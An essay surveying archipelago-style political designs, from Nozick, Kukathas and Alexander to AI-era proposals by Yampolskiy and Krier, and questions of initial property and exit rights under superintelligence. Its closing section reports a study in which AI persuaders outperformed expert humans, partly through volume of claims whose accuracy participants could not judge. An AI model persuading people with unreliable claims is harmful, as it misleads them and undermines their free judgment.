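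The essay has two versions, both dated June 7, 2014. The longer one looks like an earlier draft, since many of its sentences are rougher. In it, Alexander begins by crediting Nozick and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, with proposing the same utopia before him. In Moldbug's "Patchwork", many small sovereign states operate like companies, and residents who dislike their government have no vote but can move. Alexander writes that Nozick considered this utopia the culmination of libertarian principles and Moldbug the culmination of conservative ones, while he himself considered it the culmination of liberal ones.

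He also claimed to have had the idea independently, in a role-playing game he started in 2011. He belonged to a group that had been inventing a fictional world for ten years. Some members wanted medieval kingdoms with dragons, others wanted modern states with steel quotas, and others wanted starships. Nobody could explain why the societies with starships hadn't conquered the medieval ones. In Alexander's new game, a transhuman goddess had destroyed civilization, and her human deputy invited the surviving tribes to apply for a homeland. Each tribe chose its location and its level of technology and magic. The central government enforced those levels and kept outsiders out of each homeland.

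The claim is believable because the game solved a practical problem unrelated to political philosophy, but it covers only the game. Alexander worked out much of the detail after the game had ended, and by the time he published the essay he knew about both Nozick and Moldbug, so either might have influenced the rules. The transhuman protector also resembles Yudkowsky's Sysop, which Alexander doesn't mention among his predecessors.

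About two dozen people joined the game, and their states included a tribe of cannibals and a society in a cave modeled on Plato's Republic. The game faded after about a year, when several major players left. Alexander, who had given himself absolute power, admitted that he had also tried to shape the backstory more than some players liked.

The shorter version omits this opening and mentions Nozick once, as someone who had proposed a similar idea as a libertarian utopia. It doesn't mention Moldbug or Kukathas, although Kukathas had used the word "archipelago" in the title of his book eleven years earlier. It also doesn't discuss AI, apart from a remark that life after the singularity, the upheaval some people expect superintelligence to bring, will probably include something like virtual reality. Alexander called the archipelago an exercise in political science and did not think it was a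 practical solution, partly because no empty frontier is left to settle.

### Moving between islands and leaving the empire

Two days after Alexander's post, Sarah Constantin published *exit voice and empire* (2014), partly in reply to him. It mentions the archipelago once, in a list of schemes that rely on people leaving, and mainly disputes the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's view that leaving is simply better than trying to change things from within. The economist Otto Hirschman had called these two options *exit* and *voice*.

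Constantin objects that large organizations have advantages that small ones can't reproduce. A scientist who leaves a bad university loses its equipment, its funding and most of her colleagues. An empire can compromise by fixing a few rules for everybody and leaving the rest to local choice. Chinese writing, for example, is the same everywhere, while pronunciation varies by region. Constantin calls the fixed part a steel skeleton and the rest colored tissue paper. She grants that no set of fixed rules is completely impartial.

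In an empire, as Constantin uses the term, people can easily move from one local group to another, but they have very little voice in the fixed rules and find it very hard to leave the empire itself. She doesn't apply this to Alexander's design, but UniGov fits her definition. The young woman in the Christian town can fly to another island, but UniGov will tax and protect her there too. Constantin's preferred remedy for a failing empire is to build a rival. If the protector is a singleton, nobody can do that, so people who dislike its rules can only try to change them through voice, which empires rarely grant.

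EverythingWrongWithSSC, a later critic on LessWrong, asked in *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star* who would run UniGov. Alexander didn't explain who would command its army, train its teachers or write the curriculum. The islanders would pay taxes to UniGov but apparently have no say in it, and Alexander simply imagined that they would be proud to belong to it.

The critic also thought the communities would break up. People like strict rules for others more than for themselves, so anyone facing punishment would leave and start a new island, until most islands had one or two inhabitants. The need for food and other goods would counter this, because self-sufficient communities have to be large. People might then put up with oppression because their island produced something they couldn't do without.

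In the critic's darkest reading, the islands become a place to put people whose work nobody needs any more. If a superintelligence did all the work, that would include nearly everyone. They would depend on its goodwill, because they could no longer threaten to stop working.

Other readers complained that the critic had judged a simplified model as if it were a plan. One argued that the model is meant to help people see whether a decision, such as California leaving the United States, moves the world toward or away from an archipelago. The critic answered that conclusions about an imaginary world may not carry over to ours. If all dogs were seven feet tall, it would make sense to require training for every dog, but it doesn't follow that we should require it for real dogs. The critic's answer is fair where the argument relies on the wizard, because the real world lacks unowned land and a protector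 that nobody can overpower, though a superintelligence might supply both.

### A universe for each person

If a machine supplied everything people needed, islands of one inhabitant would be practical. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposed something close to this to solve a problem in AI safety. He reasoned that to build an AI that serves everyone, its designers must learn what each person values, combine those values and build a system that acts on the result. He expected combining the values to be the hardest step and perhaps impossible, citing work on voting such as the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a few reasonable-looking conditions at once.

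Yampolskiy would skip that step and have a superintelligence give each person a simulated universe, realistic enough to pass for the real one, and keep adjusting it to what that person would want on reflection. The user could be a king, a slave or a selfish person in a world of altruists, and could undo decisions they regretted. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, but it would suit each of them less well, so Yampolskiy wanted a "divorce" option.

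He claimed that this is strictly better for everyone except people who want others' wishes to be served less well. That exception is too narrow. Suppose Ruth wants the actual children across the valley to grow up in her faith. She wishes them only good, but a simulated valley of devout children wouldn't give her what she wants. Many people also want to live with real friends, who have wishes of their own.

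In Nozick's model, the people you imagine can leave, so nobody can stay an absolute monarch for long. Yampolskiy suggests that the other beings in a personal universe could be characters with no conscious experience. A king could tyrannize such subjects forever without hurting anyone. If the characters turned out to be conscious, his universe would be one of the evil polises that Yudkowsky feared.

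Yampolskiy also thought that users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, to avoid the distress of believing that nothing around them is real. But a person who doesn't know there is an outside can't ask to go there, so leaving would depend on someone else noticing that they would want to.

The proposal removes the need to combine people's values, but a central power still has to decide how much computing power each person gets. Yampolskiy wrote of a superintelligence serving as an "operating system" for the physical world and allocating resources to the universes. He counted this among the unsolved problems, along with users who try to sabotage other people's universes.

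Yampolskiy's proposal draws on Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and a later work on applying its method to one person at a time. He also quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagined a "Bostrom-like 'Singleton'" ruling the physical world while people live freely in virtual ones. Yampolskiy does not cite Kukathas, and he cites Nozick only indirectly, through a chapter about *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, as a source on the proposal's philosophical problems. Yampolskiy may have been thinking of Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment about a device that can give people any experience they want. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life.

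### Bargaining over spillovers

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes that people stay in the same world and bargain, rather than avoid conflict by living apart in personal universes. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining took little time or money, a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute by a private deal. Usually it takes too much time and money for everyone affected to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so the state makes a general rule instead. Krier thinks AI agents that know their owners' preferences could handle all three steps in a fraction of a second.

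One of his examples is a family whose child has asthma. Their agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a truck's agent works out whether to pay or go around. If a neighbor in labor has to get to the hospital, everyone's agent drops the price.

Mei's dam works the same way. Suppose it is worth 100 to Mei's town and costs Ruth's town 60 in lost harvests. If Ruth's town has the right to the river, Mei's town can offer 80 for permission to build, and both gain. If Mei's town has the right, Ruth's town would pay at most 60 to stop the dam, which isn't enough, so Mei's town builds it and pays nothing. The dam is built in both cases, but Ruth's town ends up 20 better off if it has the right and 60 worse off if it doesn't.

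Krier acknowledges that easy bargaining doesn't settle who should have the right in the first place, and calls this a constitutional choice. He would start with the rights that existing law recognizes and change them democratically. He concedes that wealth affects what people agree to, since a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air because he needs cash now. His remedies include giving the poor free basic agents and deciding questions such as a neighborhood's character by equal votes instead of payments.

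Krier is less convincing about people who hold out for an absurd price. He suggests that neighbors privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software combines these into one offer with the same payment for everyone, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But suppose nine owners would accept 10 and the tenth would accept 20. A single price that satisfies everyone has to be 20, and if the tenth owner claims to need 40, it rises to 40. The tenth owner risks losing the sale, but can still gain by exaggerating. Krier's other suggestion, a tax on the value people claim, deals with this better.

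In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to create congestion and make prices harder to understand. They consider the net effect on welfare an open question.

Krier's scheme takes account of the wishes that Bader's defense of Nozick sets aside. If it pains Ruth that the market town trades on the day of rest, her town can offer it money to close that day, and Mei can accept or refuse. Ruth's distress can then affect the outcome, but only as far as her town can afford to pay.

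Krier keeps the state as a "framework guarantor" that enforces contracts, defines basic rights and bans activities that could cause a catastrophe, such as making a pathogen. The phrase could almost come from Nozick, but Krier mentions neither Nozick nor Kukathas. He draws on Coase, on Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners lack local knowledge, and on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that manage shared fisheries and forests. He rejects the idea of AI as a single all-knowing mind and expects a great many specialized agents, so his protector is a partly automated state, not a superintelligence.

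### Patches of a quilt

Krier also co-wrote *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which makes a more philosophical argument for diversity. Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. They see this assumption in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which treats present disagreements as mistakes that better thinking would remove. They point out that some disagreements persist however much education and time to think people have. They therefore propose asking how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values.

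They take their image of society as a patchwork quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are courts, customs and habits of compromise. They argue that an AI should behave as each community expects, and that many overlapping authorities should govern it rather than one.

Leibo and colleagues' view resembles that of Kukathas, who also thought that people could live in peace without agreeing about justice. But the communities they describe are in contact, and they regard it as normal for groups to press their norms on outsiders, as environmentalists do when they lobby for laws that bind everyone. Their examples of what holds a society together include federal troops and courts forcing American schools to desegregate, the sort of intervention that Kukathas's Federation forbids. Their case against convergence doesn't rely on Nozick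 or Kukathas. They take the term "mistake theory" from Alexander, but not from his essay on the Archipelago.

The philosopher William MacAskill's idea of "viatopia", which he wrote about in 2026, is less closely related. A viatopia is a state of society from which people are on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. This partly resembles Nozick's argument that we should search for the best society instead of designing it in advance. But a world of separate communities would be a viatopia only if it kept people learning and able to change course. Yudkowsky's worry that separate domains could never reunite is a reason to doubt that it would.

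### Borrowing and reinvention

A post on the blog Survey & Range lists Nozick, Kukathas, Yarvin and Alexander together with the Caribbean writer Édouard Glissant, and describes the archipelago as an idea that people keep reinventing. The record after 2001 mostly fits that description. Alexander acknowledged Nozick and Moldbug as predecessors but denied learning the idea from them. Others certainly learned it from him. An unfinished page on the site Meaningness, *archipelago politics*, says it stole the term from his essay, although its author thinks such a society can't work.

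The AI proposals draw on different sources. Yampolskiy explicitly draws on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and Krier on Coase, Hayek and Ostrom. Nozick's utopia may have influenced some of the proposals indirectly, through Alexander or through libertarian ideas that circulated among people who wrote about superintelligence, but their citations don't establish this. There is even less evidence that Kukathas influenced them. His archipelago is the closest match in name to Alexander's, but nothing in Alexander's essay suggests that he had heard of it.

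## Who owns what at the start

Any plan for separate communities needs a rule about who begins with what. Yudkowsky gave each person a six-billionth of the solar system, Krier would begin with the rights that existing law recognizes, and Yampolskiy listed how to divide computing power as one of his unsolved problems. Nozick's framework also leaves the question open, since it requires a central authority to protect communities' assets but doesn't define what those assets are.

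Suppose Carlo's commune has always gathered firewood in some nearby woods, and a company from Mei's town starts felling the trees. If the woods belong to the commune, the company is stealing, but if nobody owned them and the company gained title by being the first to clear them, commune members who carry off the logs are stealing. A protector that prevents theft can't act until it knows who owns the woods.

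Asking what people want doesn't help decide who owns what at the start, even if we count only wishes about their own communities, as Bader does. Ruth's ideal town and Carlo's ideal commune might each farm the whole valley, so those wishes can conflict too. Bader holds circumstances fixed when he compares institutions, presumably including how much land each community has. That is a sensible way to compare institutions, but somebody has to allot the land first.

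### How people come to own things justly

Nozick gave a separate answer in an earlier chapter on distributive justice. He disliked that term because it suggests that somebody hands things out. In a free society, he argued, nobody is entitled to control all the resources and decide who gets them. People get what they have from one another, by exchange or as gifts, and nobody decides the overall result, just as nobody decides the overall pattern of marriages when people choose their own spouses.

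His alternative, the *entitlement theory*, has three parts:

1. *Acquisition*: a person can come to own something that nobody owned before.
2. *Transfer*: a person can come to own something by receiving it, through voluntary exchange or as a gift, from someone entitled to it.
3. *Rectification*: if someone breaks these rules, for example by theft or fraud, others may have to repair the injustice.

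A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Entitlement depends only on how people actually got their holdings, so a thief doesn't own his loot merely because his victims could have given it to him.

Nozick's entitlement theory conflicts with any requirement that shares always fit a pattern, such as equality. Nozick asks readers to start with whichever distribution they think best. Then a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Every fan was entitled to spend that money. To keep the original pattern, somebody would have to stop people from using their fair shares as they like, or keep taking the proceeds away.

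Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example is an argument against keeping shares equal, not against starting with equal shares, so it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's one-time division of the solar system.

Nozick only sketched his theory, and he declined to formulate the principle of acquisition, which would cover how people come to own unowned things. This gap is easy to overlook on Earth, where almost everything valuable already has an owner, but nobody owns the other planets. A superintelligence with no rival could hand them out, though on Nozick's view the power to do so wouldn't give it the right.

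### Taking what nobody owns

Locke thought that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labor with it. Nozick found this puzzling. If an astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars, does he own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe? And why would he gain the land instead of losing his labor? Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea doesn't come to own the sea. Perhaps labor gives people ownership because it makes things more valuable, but then it isn't clear why the laborer should own the whole object and not just the added value.

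Machines make these puzzles harder. Nozick wondered, without giving an answer, whether people who made things effortlessly, like the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* who trail flowers behind them, would have a weaker claim to what they made. Much the same question applies to an AI company whose probes clear a patch on every asteroid while its staff sleep.

Nozick assumed that any sound theory of acquisition must limit what people can take. Locke wanted them to leave "enough and as good" for others. Read strictly, this rules out almost all permanent property. Suppose Yan takes the last unclaimed plot of land before Zoe arrives. He leaves her worse off, so his claim is invalid. But then the person before Yan left him nothing he could validly claim, so that person's claim fails too, and so on back to the first settler.

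Nozick therefore adopted a weaker requirement, which he called the *Lockean proviso*. Taking something must not leave other people worse off by ending their free use of it. Losing the chance to take it for themselves doesn't count. Someone whose claim would break this rule can still make it if he compensates the people it would leave worse off.

Under the proviso, nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. If all the other water holes dry up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes either. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on her own terms, because the chemicals are still there for everyone else.

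An AI company could plausibly compare itself to the researcher and add that the proviso doesn't cover harm from competition. If its machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, wages may collapse without any breach. The proviso would apply if the company bought up all the farmland, because Nozick held that a ban on claiming all the drinkable water in the world also rules out purchasing it all.

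### One company claims the asteroid belt

The asteroid belt contains roughly 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of material, or nearly 300 million tonnes for each person alive. Suppose an AI company sends out mining machines and claims all of it. Cheap metal raises everyone else's income from 100 to 101, while the company's owners become richer than the rest of humanity combined.

If sending machines is enough to acquire the belt, which is a generous assumption given the puzzle about Mars, the claim easily passes Nozick's test. Nobody was using the asteroids, so nobody loses the use of them, and everyone is slightly richer. The claim would pass even if other people's incomes had stayed at 100, no matter how much the owners gained.

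The test may become harder to pass over time. Nozick describes someone who finds a substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes the whole supply. Nobody loses at first, because without him nobody would have had it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found it, so Nozick suggests that his right might be limited, perhaps by restricting his ability to leave the substance to his heirs. He gives a similar reason for limiting how long patents last.

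Suppose other people would have reached the belt in twenty years, and free use of it would have raised their incomes to 130. For those twenty years, the company's claim leaves them 1 better off. After that, it leaves them 29 worse off, and the company has to pay each of them 29 or let them use the belt. If several AI companies are at similar stages, others might reach the belt a few months after the first company instead of twenty years, and the first company couldn't keep the belt to itself for long without paying.

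Someone might also deny that the belt was ever free for the taking. If humanity owned it jointly and hired the company to mine it, everyone's income might be 150.

| What would have happened without the claim | Other people's income without it | Other people's income with it | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belt stays out of reach | 100 | 101 | Yes |
| Others reach it after twenty years | 100, then 130 | 101 | Only for twenty years |
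| Humanity owns it and hires the company | 150 | 101 | No |

The verdict depends almost entirely on the baseline used for comparison, and Nozick admitted that choosing the right one needed more investigation than he could give it. He thought the baseline was very low compared with what a society with private property produces, and that the proviso would therefore matter only in catastrophes. A baseline that low makes the company's position fairly easy to defend, but it also means the proviso guarantees very little to everyone else.

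### Is it manna?

Nozick opposed dividing things up afresh mainly because, he wrote, "Things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them." If a carpenter makes a chair from wood she bought, the chair is hers, and there is no further question about who should get it.

In *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), the philosopher G. A. Cohen called this claim "relevantly false". The carpenter made the chair from a tree that grew on land nobody made. Cohen asked why the people who first turned things like land into private property weren't stealing what everyone should have held in common.

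In his criticism of Rawls, Nozick considered goods that have no owner when they arrive, like manna, the food God sends from heaven to the Israelites in the Bible. He agreed that people with no special claims would probably settle on equal portions, as long as nobody could make threats or hold out for more. If the amount that fell depended on how they divided it, they might accept unequal portions that made the smallest one bigger. But he denied that this was a good model for things people produce. If the total can grow only by offering someone a larger share, that person is contributing something and may be entitled to more.

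Asteroids are like manna in that nobody made them, although somebody has to fetch them. A superintelligence's output is harder to classify, because people design and pay for the machine but it might then run for centuries without them. In a note, Nozick suggested moving step by step from manna to ordinary production and asking whether "the slightest strand of entitlement" should outweigh everything else, but he left the question open. Suppose a thousand engineers spend five years on a machine that then produces more every day than the present world economy does in a year. Their work surely entitles them to some of the output, but it is much harder to believe that it entitles them, or their shareholders, to all of it.

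Nozick's best-known argument against redistribution also weakens as less income comes from human labor. He held that taxing earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor, because taking what someone earned in five hours is like taking the five hours. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tax on goods that no one worked to produce. He wanted to extend the argument to interest and profits, but didn't do so in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

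Who first took the land and raw materials would also matter more. Nozick cited the economist David Friedman's suggestion that unimproved land and raw materials account for at most 5 percent of American national income. If that is right, mistakes about original acquisition affect a fairly small part of what people earn today. Once machines can do the work and build more machines, the main limits on production may be matter and energy, and whoever owns those could receive most of the income.

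### Three rules for first shares

The AI's owners could hold title to whatever it makes or reaches. The best case for this rule is that they brought those things about by buying the computers, hiring the engineers and risking their money, and that other people may be no poorer than if the AI had never existed. But Nozick gave makers full title only if they had bought or contracted for every resource they used that already belonged to someone. AI companies have trained their systems on the writing of millions of people who never agreed to it. If those people own what they wrote in the relevant sense, the companies' title is incomplete. Close competition also weakens the owners' case, since a company that finishes three months ahead of its rivals may have brought the benefits forward by only three months.

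Another rule would give everyone an equal claim. This is most attractive for planets and asteroids, because anyone who asks for a larger share has to give a reason, and having machines that arrived first isn't a very good one. Equal claims would also give people something to live on when their labor is worth nothing. But it is hard to say who counts as everyone. Nozick pointed out that collective ownership needs a theory of how it arises just as much as private property does. If the people alive today own the asteroids, someone born next year can ask why she doesn't. Yudkowsky proposed his minimum endowment to address this problem.

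Finally, people could keep what they have and share only the gains. Few people would have a reason to oppose this rule, since nobody loses anything and nobody has to reopen old arguments about who first owned each field. If the gains are large enough, the result is also close to equal. Suppose Ruth has 10 and Carlo has 1. If each receives 1,000, they end up with 1,010 and 1,001, and her tenfold advantage shrinks to less than 1 percent. That wouldn't help Carlo if he wants her farm, because machines can't make more land in the same valley.

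Shares in an AI company are a hard case for this rule because they are existing holdings. If the shareholders keep everything their shares bring in, nothing is left to divide. Otherwise, somebody has to separate what the shareholders already had from what the superintelligence added, which requires choosing a baseline again.

The rule also protects people who hold things unjustly. In a case like Singer's, a landowner drove a mining family's ancestors off their farm, and his descendants still have it. Nozick's principle of rectification would compare the present with the best estimate of how things would have gone without the injustice. A superintelligence might make much better estimates than a court could, but it would still need to know how far back to go, a question that Nozick raised and didn't answer. He suggested that we might use a rough rule of thumb where historical information is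 scarce. One candidate, which he thought might well be implausible, was to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, on the assumption that its members are the most likely to be descended from victims. He also allowed that past injustices might be great enough to require a larger state for a while. Someone who accepts his theory therefore can't reject a plan to share the gains without first showing that the plan isn't justified as a remedy for past injustice.

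Different rules could apply to different things. Ruth's family could keep the farm unless someone has a good claim against it, the company could get a generous payment for fetching the asteroids, and everyone could have an equal share of the rest. This seems to fit the manna passage better than any single rule would, though it leaves open how generous the payment should be.

### What Kukathas leaves unsaid

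Kukathas offers no rule for who owns what at the start. His respect for each community's own property conventions protects Ruth's farm and Carlo's common fields, but no community lives by a convention about the asteroid belt. Mei's town might recognize the company's claim while Carlo's commune holds that the asteroids belong to everybody. If the commune sends a ship to collect ore, the town will call it theft. The ban on aggression that Kukathas relies on can't settle the dispute, because whether taking the ore is aggression depends on who owns it.

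He would presumably not want a central authority to decide, since he expected the powerful to capture it. The islands would have to negotiate a convention or accept whatever arrangement emerged. But that could also favor the powerful, since the company would already be mining the belt while everyone else negotiated.

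## Whether people can still leave freely

However people come by their shares, the case for letting communities live by their own rules depends on members being able to move out. Nozick and Kukathas both tolerate harsh communities partly for this reason. But someone who says that Ruth's daughter is free to leave the religious town could mean any of four things:

- *Permission*: nobody stops her at the gate.
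- *Means*: she can pay for the journey and support herself afterwards.
- *Admission*: another community will take her.
- *Judgment*: she knows what the other communities are like and can weigh them against her own.

A person can meet one condition for leaving freely without meeting the others. A rich woman whose community forbids her to leave has the means but not the permission. A refugee may have savings but be turned away by every country. Someone with permission, money and an invitation may still stay home because she wrongly believes that outsiders kidnap travelers.

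Nozick insisted that people be allowed to leave their communities, and his central authority enforces this. He also wanted people, or at least children, to be able to judge whether to leave, though he left open how to ensure this. He recognized that moving costs money but didn't require the state to pay for it. Nor did he guarantee anyone admission to another community, so a person whom no group wants is allowed to leave but has nowhere to go.

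Kukathas also requires that people be permitted to leave, although in his Federation outsiders may not force a community to let them go. He doesn't require that they have the means to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he argued that a high cost makes leaving a harder decision but doesn't make a person less free to leave. He gave more weight than Nozick did to whether people who leave will be admitted elsewhere. In his 1992 article on cultural rights, he wrote that the freedom to leave is credible only if there is a wider society open to them. If every community were a closed village of relatives, anyone who left would have to live alone in the wild. He doesn't require that people be able to judge whether to leave, because he thinks a person can live by her conscience without ever having examined it.

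The right to leave a community means little to someone who would be destitute afterwards. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two expelled Hutterites any of their colony's communal assets. If a superintelligence assigned shares of resources to communities instead of individuals, anyone who left a community would likewise have no claim to a share.

### Promises to stay

Sometimes people give up their own permission to leave. Suppose Mei's town borrows money to build a glassworks, and the lenders agree only because thirty glassblowers promise to stay for ten years. In the third year one of them, Anton, comes to share Ruth's faith and wants to live in her town.

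Anton is in the same position as the doctor who promised to practice in the town that trained her. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the market town may keep him, but under the utopia argument it must let him go. Bader traces the conflict to two ideas of coercion. The theory of rights uses a *moralized* idea, under which force counts as coercion only if it wrongs the person. Anton signed away his right to leave for ten years, so stopping him at the gate doesn't wrong him and, in this sense, doesn't coerce him.

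The framework argument takes the simpler view that forcing Anton to stay is coercion whatever he signed, so it makes the right to leave unrestricted. It can still accept some charges for leaving. If the town would release Anton for a sum he would gladly pay, the charge doesn't keep him from the life he wants. Bader's point applies only to costs high enough to stop people from leaving.

Unrestricted exit also has drawbacks. If no promise to stay is binding, lenders won't fund a glassworks that depends on its members staying. It may also rule out some communities altogether. Suppose someone wants to join a monastery with irrevocable vows because he thinks a vow he could revoke isn't a real vow. If the protector always lets people leave, that monastery can't exist. This is awkward for an argument whose main appeal was that the framework excludes no community people might want. But if the protector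 enforces the vows, it may have to force a monk who wants to leave to stay.

English and American judges make people who break employment contracts pay damages, but they generally won't order anyone to keep working. A superintelligent protector could enforce every promise, so people's freedom to leave would depend heavily on which promises it recognized.

### Girls who can't use the right

A town can keep its members without confining them or binding them by contract. Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, argued that the people who most need the right to leave are often the least able to use it, and that in many traditional groups these people are girls. Girls tend to get less schooling than boys, and their upbringing teaches them to defer to others and think little of themselves. Their families may also marry them off before they have had a chance to choose another life.

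A brother and sister in Ruth's town might both be allowed to leave when only he realistically can. He might learn bookkeeping and travel to market every month, while she leaves school at thirteen, marries at seventeen and has three children by twenty-two.

Okin pointed out that this also reduces the sister's influence at home. The elders have a reason to listen to someone who might leave, so the brother can bargain over the town's rules and she can't. Even a woman who can leave may have to give up her family and a faith she still holds to escape one bad rule.

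Relying on exit is attractive because it seems to spare outsiders from judging a community's rules. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), an article on law and minority groups, describes an "exit right solution" that "purports to leave the choice in the hands of each group member". The sister has little choice, so outsiders who rely on exit in effect leave the decision to whoever raised her.

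Outsiders can also see submission where there isn't any. *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's reply to an earlier essay by Okin, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves. They wanted to reassure their conservative parents that school wouldn't corrupt them, and to show white boys how they expected to be treated. Parekh thought the French feminists who saw only subordination had missed this.

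His example is a good warning against assuming that every traditional woman would leave if she could. It gives less support to a town that hides the outside world, because the girls he described went to school among people who lived differently and could judge for themselves whether to stay.

There are good reasons to look beyond the right to leave, as the title of Daniel Weinstock's essay *Beyond Exit Rights* suggests. Unlike a gym membership, a faith or a family is something people are born into, and leaving one can mean losing part of who they are. Barry's *Culture and Equality* distinguishes three kinds of cost of leaving. If Ruth's daughter believes that only her church can save her soul, no government can compensate her for losing it. If her friends stop visiting, a government could perhaps do something, but it shouldn't force people to be friends. If her employer fires her for leaving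 the church, a government can and should step in. Much of what keeps people in their communities is of the first two kinds, so leaving would still be hard even if a state enforced the right to leave perfectly.

Kukathas can accept nearly all of this. He never claimed that leaving was easy, and he would ask what power Okin wants to create to make it easier. If an authority can decide that a girl's upbringing has left her unfit to choose, it can decide the same about anyone.

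His view that people are still free to leave when they would lose something by leaving is plausible for the brother, who knows what he would gain and lose by going. It doesn't work for a girl who has never heard of the market town, because she doesn't know there is a decision to make.

### What free travel would fix

Moving is hard even in rich countries where people are free to move. The economist Charles Tiebout proposed in 1956 that people move to whichever town offers the taxes and services they like best. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy*, compared this idea with American census data. About a fifth of Americans moved each year in the 1960s, and about a tenth do now. Only about 3.5 percent leave their county in a year. Of the people who say they want to move, only about one in five does, and most of those are younger renters. The most common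 reason they give is wanting a nicer house, and the least common is unhappiness with public services.

The fact that people stay somewhere is weak evidence that the place suits them. Muldoon worries that letting people sort themselves by moving mostly serves those already well off. Towns with as many residents as they want also tend to obstruct newcomers.

A superintelligence could remove most of these obstacles. It could move Ruth's daughter and her belongings anywhere, build her a house and teach her the local language. If it also gave her her own share of resources, she wouldn't have to find work. It could show her what daily life in the commune is like, including its quarrels. Existing communities could still refuse her, but if she had her own land and machines to farm it, she could start a new one, and the superintelligence could find other people who wanted the same thing.

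Leaving an online community is easy, but it can mean losing most of the people in it. *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia* (2014), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whose title plays on Nozick's, examines a dispute on the discussion site Reddit. In late 2013 the moderators of its politics section banned links to a list of publications, including the Huffington Post and Mother Jones. Anyone on Reddit can start a new section in moments and run it as they like, so the unhappy readers could have left. But the section had over three million readers, and those who objected had helped build it over most of a decade. A new section would have had the rules they wanted but almost nobody to talk to.

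Grimmelmann explains that people use such sites to be with each other. Leaving a platform means leaving the people on it, and "if no one wants to be the first to leave, no one will leave." Whoever runs the platform can take advantage of this.

Free travel wouldn't solve that problem, because Ruth's daughter can't take her friends with her unless they want to come. A superintelligence might solve part of it by privately asking everyone whether they would move if enough others did, and telling them the result only if enough said yes. This would help if half the town secretly wanted to go, but not if she were the only one.

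People who leave may also find themselves governed in much the same way elsewhere. In *No Mods, No Masters* (2025), Grimmelmann and Sobel argued that online communities above a moderate size tend to develop officials who settle disputes by set procedures, even when their founders wanted no officials. People who leave to escape a particular rule can still find a place without it, but those who leave to escape being governed will probably be disappointed unless they want to live in very small groups.

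### Talking people into staying

A community with strong AI could try to make sure that nobody wanted to leave, and free travel and an invitation would then be of no use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how good current systems are at changing people's minds, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

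The human persuaders had plenty of reason to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid time to research them. The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
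| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more material. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their minds more when a persuader made more factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell who was giving them false information.

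In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed the participants in the policy experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

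Persuasion of this kind is far from making someone love her town. The participants were adults who had signed up for paid studies, the persuaders were strangers, and the topics were policies and a £1 donation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust, so Ruth might still be better than any machine at persuading her own daughter. They also leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last, which matters because a town could talk to a child every day for eighteen years and keep out anyone who disagreed.

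The advantage could also help people leave. If Mei's town could get an AI into the valley, that AI could argue for the market town just as well. So a lot depends on who decides which AI systems the child may talk to. In most designs for separate communities, her parents or her town decide.

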